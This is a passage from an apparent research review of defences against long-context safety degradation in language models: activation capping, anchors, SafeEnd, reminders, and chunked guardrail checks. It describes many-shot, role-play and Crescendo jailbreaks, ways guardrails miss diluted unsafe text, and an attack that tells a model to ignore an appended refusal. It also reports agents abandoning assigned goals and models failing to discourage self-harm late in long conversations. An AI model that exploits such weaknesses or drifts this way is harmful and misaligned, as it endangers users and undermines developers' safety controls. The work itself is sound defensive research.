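Short training carried over well to moderate lengths but not to the longest texts, where the model did no better than guessing. SoLoPO did best on all three tests, with its largest advantage on the longest texts. This supports the idea that training on short examples helps more at long lengths if it also links short texts to long ones. But the "long" training used 7,500 tokens, so the table doesn't compare SoLoPO with training at the lengths of the hardest test. When SoLoPO was used with two other forms of preference optimization, it scored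 about 31 on the longest texts, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

LongPO may also be hard to use on larger models. In *OPSDL*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce it on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but training failed to converge. In their own method, the model writes a response with the full document in its context, then calculates how likely each token of that response would have been if it had seen only the relevant excerpt. Training raises the probability of tokens that are more likely with the excerpt than with the full document, and lowers the probability of tokens that are less likely with the excerpt.

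On RULER at 128,000 tokens, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 25.1 to 73.8 and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 46.7 to 80.9. The Qwen team's million-token versions of these models scored higher, at 81.8 and 89.4. At least for capability, then, the model's behaviour on short text was a useful guide but did not fully replace extensive long-context training.

### The nearest tests on safety

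Researchers have used almost the same training to make models resist jailbreaks. In consistency training, the model sees a harmful request both directly and inside a wrapper, such as a role-play, and learns to respond to the wrapped request as it does to the direct one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) report in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that this made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks. For comparison, they also tried DPO, with the response to the direct request as preferred and the response to the wrapped request as rejected. This setup has the same structure as LongPO, with a jailbreak in place of the long document.

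*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that closely resembles Zhang and colleagues'. The model responds to the wrapped request, and a frozen copy that is given only the direct request scores each token of the response. Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions and tested them on 100 others. Jailbreaks succeeded on 32 to 38 percent of the test requests before training and on at most 1 percent afterwards. The trained models also resisted about 99 percent of attacks from another model that Han and colleagues had trained to break them.

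These results show that a model can learn to apply its own refusals when irrelevant text surrounds a request. But the wrappers were short, and Han and colleagues did not measure long-context performance. Replacing each wrapper with 100,000 tokens of unrelated text would directly test short-to-long training for safety.

Moving from jailbreaks to long contexts also calls for caution. The model should ignore a jailbreak wrapper, which is there to mislead, but a long context may contain the reason to refuse. The method is therefore safe only if the short version keeps everything that bears on the decision. This is often possible for the groups of harm that Huang and colleagues distinguish. The request alone is enough when it contains the harm, but if the harm is in a planted statement, the excerpt must include that statement. Many-shot jailbreaking is an exception, because removing the earlier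 conversations removes the attack.

Simulating length with short examples is harder when a request is harmful only in combination with something said much earlier. If the excerpt contained only the question about chocolate, the model would probably answer it as it would for a worried owner. Training on that as the preferred answer would then teach the model to ignore the user's earlier statement about the neighbour's dog. LongPO's procedure doesn't prevent this, because it ensures that the excerpt contains enough information to answer the question, but judging whether to answer may require more.

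## Correcting the model at run time

Run-time correction intervenes while the model is running, without changing its weights as skipped positions and short-to-long preference do. The argument for it is that a long context can't erase what a model learned in safety training, because processing text changes only the model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token. If a model refuses a request in a new chat but complies after 50 turns, it must still be able to refuse, and the developer only has to restore that behaviour.

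*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation that supports this. A jailbreak instructed Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and the model answered a series of unethical questions. The user then asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's activations gradually returned to their normal range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the runs, although no one had retrained it or reminded it of any rule.

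However, this argument covers only behaviour the model has already learned. If a model never learned to recognize a harmful step in a long rollout, correction at run time cannot restore that ability. More caution also may not help the model find a fact it has overlooked.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how far it has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 responses per character. A judge model checked whether each response fitted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those that did. They also averaged the activations over 1,200 responses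 in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation in other roles

The projection of an activation h onto this axis, written ⟨h, v⟩, measures how close the model is to its usual character. To test whether this projection predicts harmful answers, the researchers had Qwen begin 2,750 conversations in various roles and then asked it harmful questions. Qwen very rarely gave harmful answers when it had started near the Assistant end. Farther away, the result depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

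Activation capping keeps the model from moving too far along the axis. At each chosen layer, it replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the threshold and v is scaled to length 1. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and brings the projection up to 10. Despite its name, the cap works here as a floor.

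The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, which was close to the average for ordinary Assistant responses. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped several at every token: layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen, and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. Without capping, the three models gave harmful responses to these prompts 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent according to the paper, or roughly 50 percent according to Anthropic's summary. Even with the larger reduction, about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still succeed. The researchers used these same jailbreaks to choose the layers and threshold, so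 the reduction may be smaller on new ones.

Capping did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved the scores slightly. None of these four tests used long contexts.

### Drift in ordinary conversations

Jailbreaks change a model's persona abruptly, but Lu and colleagues also found gradual drift in conversations without any attack. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

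The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how much that position changed from the previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before, although each message also reflects the conversation so far. If so, a single intervention at run time might work without having to undo a large accumulated change.

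Capping also helped in several simulated conversations that had ended badly without it. In one, a distressed user told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognized signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These are selected examples, and the researchers don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

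Capping requires access to the model's activations, so customers who use a model through a commercial interface can't apply it. The researchers did not test any leading commercial model or any model trained to reason at length before answering.

Another experiment raises doubts about how much of a model's behaviour the axis controls. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant end of the axis after a long coding session. The model's activations moved as intended, but its answers didn't return to their usual style, and they scored slightly worse. The experiment added a fixed vector at only one layer, so capping activations at several layers could still have an effect.

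### An anchor in a coding session of 9,643 steps

An anchor is a short safety reminder or example inserted into a long context. It requires no access to the model's internals. Ding and colleagues tested one in a larger study of how coding sessions change the way models talk about themselves.

They mainly used a real session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They copied the context at 12 points and, in each copy, asked the model questions unrelated to the task, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" This left the original session undisturbed. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3, giving high scores for saying that an AI has no personal preferences and low scores for simply claiming to love Python.

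For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. They defined drift as the score after the filler minus the score after the real session. This controls for length, so positive drift means that the content of the session lowered the score.

The test covered 23 models from ten organizations, 22 of them at all 12 points. The gap was at least 0.3 points for 17 of the models. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.28 for GPT-5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. All the models read the same Claude transcript, so most were responding to another model's words.

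The session was very long, but the main test used excerpts of only about 30,000 characters, or roughly 7,500 tokens. The researchers later repeated the test with complete histories and found a similar pattern. Drift also began early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25.

Compaction, the summarizing of earlier history when the context window fills, did not reliably restore the models' usual style, even though it could remove the text that caused the drift. Over the first five compactions in the main session, drift increased about as often as it decreased in the four Claude models tested. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average change in drift was only −0.03 points.

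The anchor worked much better. It consisted of two user messages with scripted replies, totaling about 78 tokens. One message reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about its relationship with the user. The other gave an example of answering with a single command and no explanation. The anchor brought nearly all the models close to the top score. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was still strong about 100 messages later.

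The follow-up also compared the anchor with other insertions in ten sessions:

| Text inserted | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Example of writing short headings | 1.90 |
| Example of converting units | 2.00 |
| Example of a short numbered summary | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The three unrelated examples produced between a quarter and a little under half of the anchor's gain, so part of the anchor's effect came from interrupting the session with a short, disciplined exchange. Repeating the instructions worked at least as well as the anchor, but it used about 160 tokens and put one copy immediately before the question.

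### How far register is from safety

Ding and colleagues measured a model's register, meaning the way it speaks. A model that says it prefers Python has changed its register without doing anything dangerous. The study contained no harmful requests, so neither a score of 0 nor a score of 3 shows whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

The anchor was also easier to apply than a safety reminder would be. It was a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and the test questions that followed were about the model's preferences. The high scores show that models followed a recent instruction that closely matched the question. A developer can't write an equally specific reminder for every harmful request that might come up in a long task.

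The size of the drift is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.165 points on the main judge's scores but only 0.037 on the combined scores of five judges. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted more. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had almost none.

Changes in register can still cause practical problems. When asked for one command with no introduction, some models wrote much longer answers after the real session than after the filler, and the Claude models often broke the required format. The anchor largely fixed both problems, but a later test found that its reminder about being an assistant added almost nothing to format compliance. On formats the anchor hadn't demonstrated, Claude Sonnet 5 complied 90 percent of the time with the anchor, 89 percent with the unit-conversion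 example, and 82 percent with neither.

### One refusal after many harmful answers

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an inserted example can restore refusals. The researchers first examined how many-shot jailbreaking changes a model's activations by placing between 1 and 16 harmful question-and-answer pairs before a fixed harmful request. With one pair, the activations at the end of the prompt lay among those of other harmful requests. As the number of pairs grew, the activations moved steadily toward the region of harmless requests, and they reached it by 16 pairs.

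The researchers interpret this drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. Each harmful example shifts the activations in roughly the way that a small training step on the same example would. A refusal should then push in the opposite direction:

total shift ≈ shift from harmful examples + shift from the refusal

Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange after the user's request. In it, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant declines and recommends following security guidelines. The table shows how often attacks with 32 examples succeeded on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Crescendo is an attack that escalates over several turns, and MUSE fine-tunes models for safety on such conversations.

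| Model and attack | No defence (%) | MUSE (%) | SafeEnd (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot | 63.5 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Crescendo | 77.0 | 31.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, many-shot | 39.5 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Crescendo | 48.8 | 18.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, many-shot | 10.2 | Not tested | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o, Crescendo | 46.0 | Not tested | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, many-shot | 10.5 | Not tested | 4.2 |
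| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Crescendo | 57.0 | Not tested | 0 |

A single refusal thus did more than safety fine-tuning on the two open models. It also kept working as the researchers increased the number of harmful examples to 256. The exact size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper gives two figures for the undefended Qwen model with 32 examples, 39.5 and 22 percent.

The refusal gave more protection the later it appeared in the context. On Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded 58 percent of the time with the refusal at the start, 42.5 percent with it in the middle and 4.2 percent with it at the end. A safety example in the system prompt might therefore offer little protection once enough harmful examples follow it.

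This also complicates the researchers' explanation that the refusal corrects the activations at the harmful request. In these models a token can draw only on earlier text, so a refusal placed after the request can't change how the model has already processed it, only what the model computes afterwards, including its response. The defence may work because the model copies the most recent example, which would explain why position matters without any comparison to fine-tuning.

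SafeEnd measures refusals directly, so it is more relevant to safety than ContextEcho, but its prompts were short, averaging about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens depending on the model. The test shows that one example can overcome many bad precedents, but not that it can overcome 200,000 tokens of other text. Chen and colleagues also did not test attacks designed to defeat the defence, leaving them to future work. For instance, an attacker who knew that a fixed refusal would follow the request could instruct the model to ignore that refusal.

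### When to remind a model, and of what

A developer who uses reminders has to decide when to insert them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared reminders on a fixed schedule with reminders triggered by measured drift. The study ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with moderate or severe symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) who was telling a friend about the school day.

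Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over the conversation, so the model had largely stopped playing the role it was given. The fixed schedule had three interventions. The triggered version added one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its starting value.

| Content of the intervention | Timing | Reduction in the rate of drift |
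|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | Fixed | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | Triggered | 27% |
| Full description of the role | Fixed | 35% |
| Full description of the role | Triggered | 38% |
| New instruction about the behaviour that had changed | Triggered | 87% |

The small advantage of triggered timing was within the margin of error. Triggering also didn't reduce the number of reminders, since the triggered versions typically intervened four or five times. Leins and colleagues suggest that a triggered reminder comes too late, because the trigger detects drift only once it is large, while a scheduled reminder can come sooner.

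Measuring drift was much more useful for deciding what the intervention should contain. In the most effective condition, a separate model compared the student's recent and earlier behaviour item by item and wrote a short instruction about the differences. Drift fell to about an eighth of its original rate.

The researchers removed each intervention from the context after the model's next reply. This may explain why the effects faded between interventions, while the anchor in ContextEcho, which stayed in the context, kept working for about 100 messages.

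The study didn't measure safety, and the drift it observed may differ from safety drift. Models playing a distracted student probably drifted toward their normal, attentive behaviour, whereas safety drift takes a model away from its normal behaviour. The results do suggest comparing specific instructions with a general reminder to follow safety rules. For example, if an assistant had begun giving medical advice that should come from a professional, a monitor could instruct it to stop recommending doses and refer the user to a doctor.

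### OpenAI's safety summaries

Sometimes a model needs a specific fact rather than a reminder of a rule. In the example of the neighbour's dog, a note that the user had talked about getting rid of the dog would explain why the question about chocolate was dangerous, while a general reminder to be careful would not.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced notes of this kind in ChatGPT. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual summaries of earlier signs of risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They are mainly meant to connect separate conversations, since a request may look harmless in a new chat even though the user revealed a dangerous intention in an earlier one.

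The same announcement includes the gains of 50 and 16 percent in long single conversations reported earlier. Most of those gains probably came from changes other than the summaries, which OpenAI describes as a way to carry information between conversations. OpenAI attributes the gains to "these updates", which also included new policies and training to recognize warning signs that build up within a conversation. It hasn't published a comparison with and without the summaries.

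The results for several conversations are closer to a test of the summaries. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm, though OpenAI again gave no starting rates. OpenAI had also trained the model to use the summaries more carefully, so the summaries and the training may both have contributed.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a summary could lead ChatGPT to treat an ordinary request as a sign of danger, and the user might not know why. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

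### Cost, access and side effects

The methods differ in what they require and in how well researchers have tested them:

| Method | Added cost per request | Access needed | Effect when nothing is wrong | Length of safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | Small calculation per token in 8 or 16 layers | Model's activations | No overall loss on four capability tests | Mostly single prompts |
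| Anchor in ContextEcho | About 78 tokens, inserted once | Messages sent to the model | Also changes the style of models that haven't drifted | Not tested for safety |
| SafeEnd | About 0.05 seconds | Text after the user's request | Slightly more needless refusals | Average of up to about 5,300 tokens |
| Instructions about specific behaviour | Calls to judge and monitor models | Messages sent to the model | Not measured | Not tested for safety |
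| Safety summaries | Not published | User's earlier conversations | No clear change in users' preferences | Not published |

Most of these methods require very little computation compared with processing a long context. Llama 3.3 70B's activations have 8,192 components, so capping 16 layers takes about 260,000 multiplications per token, while the model performs about 70 billion. A 78-token anchor lengthens a 200,000-token context by 0.04 percent. Monitoring is the exception, because each check requires a model to read part of the conversation. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, four judges rated each conversation seven times, which made 28 judge calls for 14 replies, though a product could use fewer. A separate guardrail model also has to read the conversation, and it needs additional techniques to handle long inputs. *LongGuard* proposes splitting the text into chunks or sharpening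 the attention of safety-relevant heads.

The greatest uncertainty is how much harm these methods might do when the model is already behaving well. Anthropic explains that capping changes activations only when they leave their normal range, whereas constantly steering them toward the Assistant could damage capabilities. But the threshold is close to the average for ordinary Assistant responses, so capping probably makes small changes to many responses that need no correction. It could also interfere with legitimate role-play, such as when a novelist asks for a convincing villain.

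Research on steering shows why capability tests may miss such problems. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, adjusted models' activations to reduce needless refusals. The models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests, but they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also found that steering for other purposes can make models comply with more harmful requests. It traced the damage to a single direction within the steering vector, and removing this direction restored most of the lost safety. Capping pushes models toward their safer character, so it may not have this effect, but a developer would need to test for it with many kinds of attack.

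SafeEnd's side effects were small in the published tests. Needless refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 9.0 to 9.2 percent on one set of harmless questions and from 8.0 to 8.4 percent on another. For Qwen2.5 7B, they rose from 19.3 to 19.7 percent and from 1.6 to 3.2 percent. MUSE caused much larger increases, to 28 percent in one case. However, none of these questions followed a long list of harmful examples. If a content moderator pasted in 200 abusive exchanges and asked the model to sort them by type, a defence that responds to the pattern of the context could mistake the request for an attack.

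## Whether distance, dilution or content does the damage

A longer context can weaken safety behaviour in three ways. It can put more tokens between a request and the text that shows the request is harmful (distance). It can reduce that text's share of the context and of the model's attention (dilution). It can also add material that itself changes how the model behaves, such as earlier concessions or an attacker's instructions (content). The three usually grow together, so comparing short and long contexts can't separate their effects.

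The cause determines which remedy can work. Skipping positions, as SkipAlign does, addresses only distance. Dilution calls for either chunking, in which a model checks a long text piece by piece, or an anchor close to the request. Only realistic long examples train a model to cope with the content of its context. If content causes most of the damage, a developer who lengthens safety examples with neutral text will spend compute on full-length training without fixing the main problem.

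### Harmful text among neutral text

*LongGuard*, an August 2026 study of guardrail models, is the most detailed attempt to separate these causes. It placed short texts from 17 public safety benchmarks, each labelled safe or unsafe, at different depths among Wikipedia passages. The complete inputs ran from 256 to 32,768 words, or about 340 to 44,000 tokens. To keep the filler neutral, the study excluded any passage flagged by at least one of several guardrails.

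They tested 15 guardrails (13 models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting). The 50-point average loss mentioned earlier is in unsafe recall, the share of unsafe texts that a guardrail flags. The share of safe texts that the guardrails passed fell by only about 1 point between the shortest and longest inputs, so they mostly erred by calling unsafe text safe. ShieldGemma 9B flagged nothing from 16,000 words onwards. A few models also stopped giving usable verdicts, and at the longest length the researchers couldn't interpret 40 percent of WildGuard's outputs. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B held up best, with its unsafe recall falling from 84 to 69 percent.

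The researchers also filled contexts of the same lengths with copies of the unsafe text, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Each of the 13 models counts once in the averages below.

| Input | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text among neutral text | 76% | 25% |
| Unsafe text repeated | 85% | 68% |

Recall fell by 51 points with neutral text and by 18 with repetition. The researchers attribute the 33-point difference, about two-thirds of the decline with neutral text, to dilution. They suggest that the other 18 points come from effects of length itself, such as inputs that exceed a model's context window.

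However, repetition removes distance as well as dilution, because one copy always comes right before the guardrail's verdict. It also gives the guardrail many chances to detect the harm, so the comparison alone can't rule out distance as the cause of the 33 points.

Distance is an unlikely explanation, because guardrails detected unsafe text better at the very beginning than in the middle, although the beginning is farthest from the verdict. When the guardrails checked a model's response, the beginning was the best position at every length. When the unsafe text came at the very end of a user's prompt, very close to the verdict, average recall still fell to 55 percent at 16,000 words and 31 percent at 32,000.

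### From attention to verdict

In six of the guardrails, the researchers then measured how strongly the last token before the verdict attended to the unsafe text. Between the shortest and longest inputs, this attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The input had grown 128-fold, so the models compensated for much of the dilution, but not all of it.

A guardrail's verdict depends on the scores it gives to the possible answers:

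margin = score of "unsafe" − score of "safe"

The guardrail flags a text when the margin is positive. As attention to the unsafe text fell, the average margin shrank in all six models, and in several the margin became negative for many unsafe texts. With repeated text, attention did not fall and margins showed no general decline.

Attention, margin and recall also moved together after the researchers controlled for length, with partial correlations of 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. Correlations can't establish that one step causes the next, so the researchers also hid parts of the input. When they hid the filler and gave the guardrails only the unsafe text, recall rose from 48 to 70 percent. When they hid the unsafe text and gave the guardrails the same amount of filler, the guardrails flagged 24 percent of the inputs, presumably as false alarms. Removing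 the competing text therefore helped only because the harmful text remained.

Guardrail models rely heavily on a small set of attention heads to find unsafe text. The 5 percent of heads that attended most to such text accounted for 28 to 52 percent of all attention to it, depending on the model. The heads that most consistently favoured unsafe text over filler were mainly between 40 and 70 percent of the way through the layers. Guardrail training had mostly strengthened heads that already picked out unsafe text, and the ranking of heads was much the same in the general models from which developers had built the guardrails. This fits the argument that short safety training builds on long-context skills a model already has, although those skills were not enough here.

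These heads explain only part of the failure. Multiplying their attention to the unsafe text by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while hiding the filler raised it by 22 points. Applying the same multiplier to randomly chosen heads had no benefit.

### Two fixes that need no training

The first fix, chunked detection, splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, has the guardrail check each piece, and flags the whole input if any piece is unsafe. This reduces dilution because harmful text makes up a larger share of the piece it appears in than of the whole input.

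Attention-head sharpening instead divides the attention scores in the selected heads by a number τ below 1, which widens the gaps between high and low scores. In the earlier example, a safety token with a score of 5 received about 1.5 percent of the attention among 10,000 tokens with scores of 0. With τ at 0.5, that score doubles to 10, the others stay at 0, and the token's share rises to about 69 percent. The method therefore works only if the head already scores the harmful text above the filler.

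The best settings depended on length, so the researchers chose them separately for each length and for prompts and responses. They then tested six guardrails on five sets of long inputs, including many-shot jailbreaks and long model responses.

| Measure | No fix | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection score on five test sets | 62 | 84 | 74 |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged in the main test | 17% | 29% | 22% |
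| Text processed at 32,768 words, relative to one check | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Access needed | Verdicts | Verdicts | The model's attention |

The average gains were 22 points for chunking and 13 for sharpening. They varied widely, and PolyGuard, which already did well on these tests, gained nothing from chunking.

Chunking produces more false alarms because every piece is another chance to make one. If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.3 percent of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless text of 512 pieces with probability 1 − 0.997⁵¹², or about 79 percent. In the main test, with 64-word pieces, the guardrails flagged 75 percent of safe texts at the longest length. Larger pieces reduced this to 35 percent. The rate could be higher on real documents, since the researchers had removed the Wikipedia passages most likely to cause false alarms.

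Chunking also can't detect harm that arises only when distant passages are combined. If one piece contains the user's wish to get rid of a neighbour's dog and another contains the question about chocolate, a guardrail might pass both. The tests wouldn't reveal this weakness, because they used texts that were unsafe on their own.

### From guardrails to conversational models

Guardrail models are classifiers trained almost entirely on short text. They have to detect harmful material anywhere in an input and give a single verdict on the whole. In a conversation, the harmful request often comes last and is explicit about its aim, which makes it much easier to detect. A conversational model can also reason before it answers, or stop partway through an answer. But reasoning does not reliably protect against dilution. Two of the guardrails in *LongGuard* write out their reasoning as well as a verdict,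 and they still lost 44 and 63 points of unsafe recall.

Dilution does affect general models when their task is to find harmful text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open chat models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. As the lists grew, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences. The models could still estimate roughly how many there were, but increasingly picked the wrong ones. A model might therefore detect that a document contains something harmful but be unable to connect it to a request.

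The models also detected harmful sentences best near the beginning of the list and worst near the end, so greater distance from the answer did not make detection harder. The main tests used at most about 6,000 tokens, and they measured detection, not refusal. A model could detect a harmful passage and comply anyway, or refuse a harmful request without using the passage.

### Distance without competing text

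Distance hurts performance on some tasks even when no other text competes for the model's attention. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separated the facts in a problem from the question about them and blocked the model from attending to anything in between. The model could attend only to the text it would have seen in a short problem, but the question was up to 30,000 positions farther from the facts. Skipping positions in training creates the same situation.

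| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: short score, change at 30,000 | Mistral 7B: short score, change at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97, −50 | 66, −34 |
| School mathematics | 86, −20 | 65, −15 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 63, −21 | 54, −12 |
| Coding | 57, −50 | 35, −8 |

Losing the facts doesn't fully explain the models' errors. In a related test with essays as filler, Llama could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them fell by 24 percent.

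Scores fell even when the facts were right next to the question, so distance was not the only problem. With 30,000 blank spaces placed before both, Du and colleagues found drops of up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. The models could still attend to the blank spaces, so dilution may explain some of this. Scores fell less for larger commercial models. GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task with 30,000 blank spaces between the facts and the question.

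These are capability results, but they suggest that the cause of a safety failure may depend on the task. Spotting an openly harmful passage resembles the guardrails' task, in which dilution mattered most. Working out that two distant facts together make a request harmful is closer to the problems Du and colleagues used, so distance could matter more there. If so, skipped positions would be most useful for the harms that chunking misses.

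Distance may also explain why padding after the task hurt agents' performance more than padding before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models rarely have to attend across such long distances during training.

### When the content itself shifts behaviour

Related filler had opposite effects on guardrails and chat models. In *LongGuard*, unsafe recall was about 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on a related subject than when it was chosen at random. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to risk. But the chat models that Lu and colleagues tested were least safe with related documents. A related document helps a classifier recognize the subject, but it may give a chat model material for a harmful answer or make the request seem legitimate.

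This effect was smaller for the two Llama 3.1 models than for the GPT models. The Llama models were about equally unsafe with random words, unrelated documents and related ones, so the presence of other text, whatever its content, caused most of the loss of safety. A remedy for dilution might therefore help one model much more than another.

Related text can also make guardrails less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding retrieved documents changed guardrails' verdicts on an average of 11 percent of user requests and 8 percent of responses. Most of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

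For agents, the clearest comparison comes from *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in simulated stock trading. The agents' standing goal was to minimize emissions, but they first spent up to 64 steps pursuing profit. When they were supposed to return to the original goal, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and the drift was greater after longer profit-seeking phases.

The researchers then replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length, which preserved distance and dilution but removed the agents' earlier actions. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and rose only slightly with length. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agents' replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents copied patterns in their own past output. The researchers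 call this evidence only suggestive. The test also partly measured lost capability, because an agent that copied the random strings couldn't trade at all.

Newer agents resist direct pressure better than older ones, but they can still follow bad examples in their context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models kept to their goal under pressure in a similar simulation, but often abandoned it when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

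Earlier context does not have to be coherent to affect how a model speaks. Ding and colleagues found that coding sessions in shuffled order, and sessions from unrelated work, changed how models spoke about as much as the original session did. The change appeared early, then weakened slightly with longer exposure to the same kind of content.

In real conversations about delusions, the decline continues for much longer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the chat histories of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, with current models writing the next reply at each point. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the replies failed to discourage self-harm 30 percent of the time, and 41 percent of the time with 350 earlier messages from the same conversation added.

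Bad precedents in the earlier assistant replies don't account for the whole decline. When Moore and colleagues controlled for how often those replies had already shown the behaviour in question, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 points and lowered the rate of replies discouraging harm by about 4. But the added messages also contained more of the user's beliefs and distress, so the remaining effect isn't evidence that length alone was responsible.

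Content can have a large effect even when length stays the same. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares conversations that have the same structure and rising distress but differ in whether they include a delusional premise. Early on, the premise made models more likely to intervene. At the most dangerous stage, it made them less likely to intervene, especially the smaller open models. A model trained on distress alone could therefore fail to intervene when a delusion is present, however long its training examples were.

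### An experiment to separate the causes

No published experiment has compared all three causes on the same harmful requests. Even when Huang and colleagues compared training examples with and without their long contexts, distance, dilution and content all changed together.

A better test could start with 1,000 short conversations in which an early statement makes a later request harmful, as in the example of the dog. Each would have a harmless counterpart, such as one in which a worried owner asks the same question about chocolate. Researchers would then present every conversation in five forms, at several lengths up to 128,000 tokens:

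| Form | Distance | Dilution | Influential content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | No | No | No |
| Skipped positions between statement and request | Yes | No | No |
| Neutral text before the whole conversation | No | Yes | No |
| Neutral text between statement and request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real history between statement and request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The real history should give no legitimate reason to change the answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes context in which someone tries to change the model's position from material the model only reads while working, and the test should include a history of each kind. A further version could keep the user's messages but replace the assistant's replies, to measure how those earlier replies affect the answer.

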